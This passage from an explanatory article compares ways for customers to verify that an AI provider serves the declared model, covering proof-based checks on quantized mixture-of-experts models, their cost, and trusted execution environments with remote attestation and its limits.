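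In tests on the two quantized models, checks on the experts' weights caught every substituted computation. Checks on the router, which decides which experts process each token, did much worse. When Song swapped one expert for a single token, the check caught 11.5% of the swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some experts tie exactly for the last place among those chosen, and the check must accept either one.

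The full system has run only on small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, it accepted one honest reply and rejected 13 attacks, among them int4 weights, slightly altered weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. Those tests used 8 and 4 samples instead of 105 per group. With 8 samples, an attack that corrupted half of the computation would go undetected about once in 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B ran with even fewer samples. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only selected matrix products, made some of the weights public, and did not link the proofs to the served reply.

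With 153 samples on the 0.6-billion-weight model, a proof took 103 times as long as generating the reply. FlashProve had a similar overhead on Maverick, which has about 670 times as many weights. Song proposes proving at most 1% of replies, so that proofs use less compute in total than serving. Recording the values for every reply also reduces throughput, by 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

### Trusted execution environments

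Cai and colleagues at Berkeley, whose statistical tests failed to detect many quantized copies, recommend serving the model from a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed chip area in which AFTUNE recomputes activations. A customer can check what runs inside it through remote attestation:

1. The chip's maker installs a secret key in each chip at the factory.
2. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the weights.
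3. The chip signs the hashes. The customer checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. The environment encrypts its connection to the customer, so the provider cannot swap the reply on the way.

Attestation compares hashes rather than activations, logits or text, so runtime noise and quantization drift don't affect it, and the provider can keep using its ordinary floating-point kernels. An undeclared fp8 copy has a different hash because its weights are different. The provider could also leave the weight file unchanged and quantize the weights or the KV cache while the model runs. The attestation reveals this only if the hashes also cover the software's settings, so customers should insist that they do.

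Trusted hardware slows inference far less than generating a cryptographic proof does. According to the Berkeley figures that Song cites, an H100 lost 2.9% of its throughput when it handled 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handled one at a time. A busy commercial service is closer to the 64-request case.

In return, according to Song, the customer has to trust the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are ways to extract secrets from indirect traces such as timing or power use. Someone who obtained a signing key could attest to software that never ran, and the check includes no measurement of the text or activations that could expose the false attestation. The method also requires particular chips. Song notes that the attestation for graphics chips does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so a provider that runs one model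 on several kinds of hardware could attest only part of its service.

A hash also identifies the serving software but doesn't show what it does. If the software is public, anyone can build and inspect it. A provider that keeps the software private would have to show it to an auditor, who confirms that the hash belongs to software that loads the declared model at the declared precision and adds no hidden instructions. The customer then depends on that auditor much as a FlashProve customer depends on whoever vouches for the commitment.
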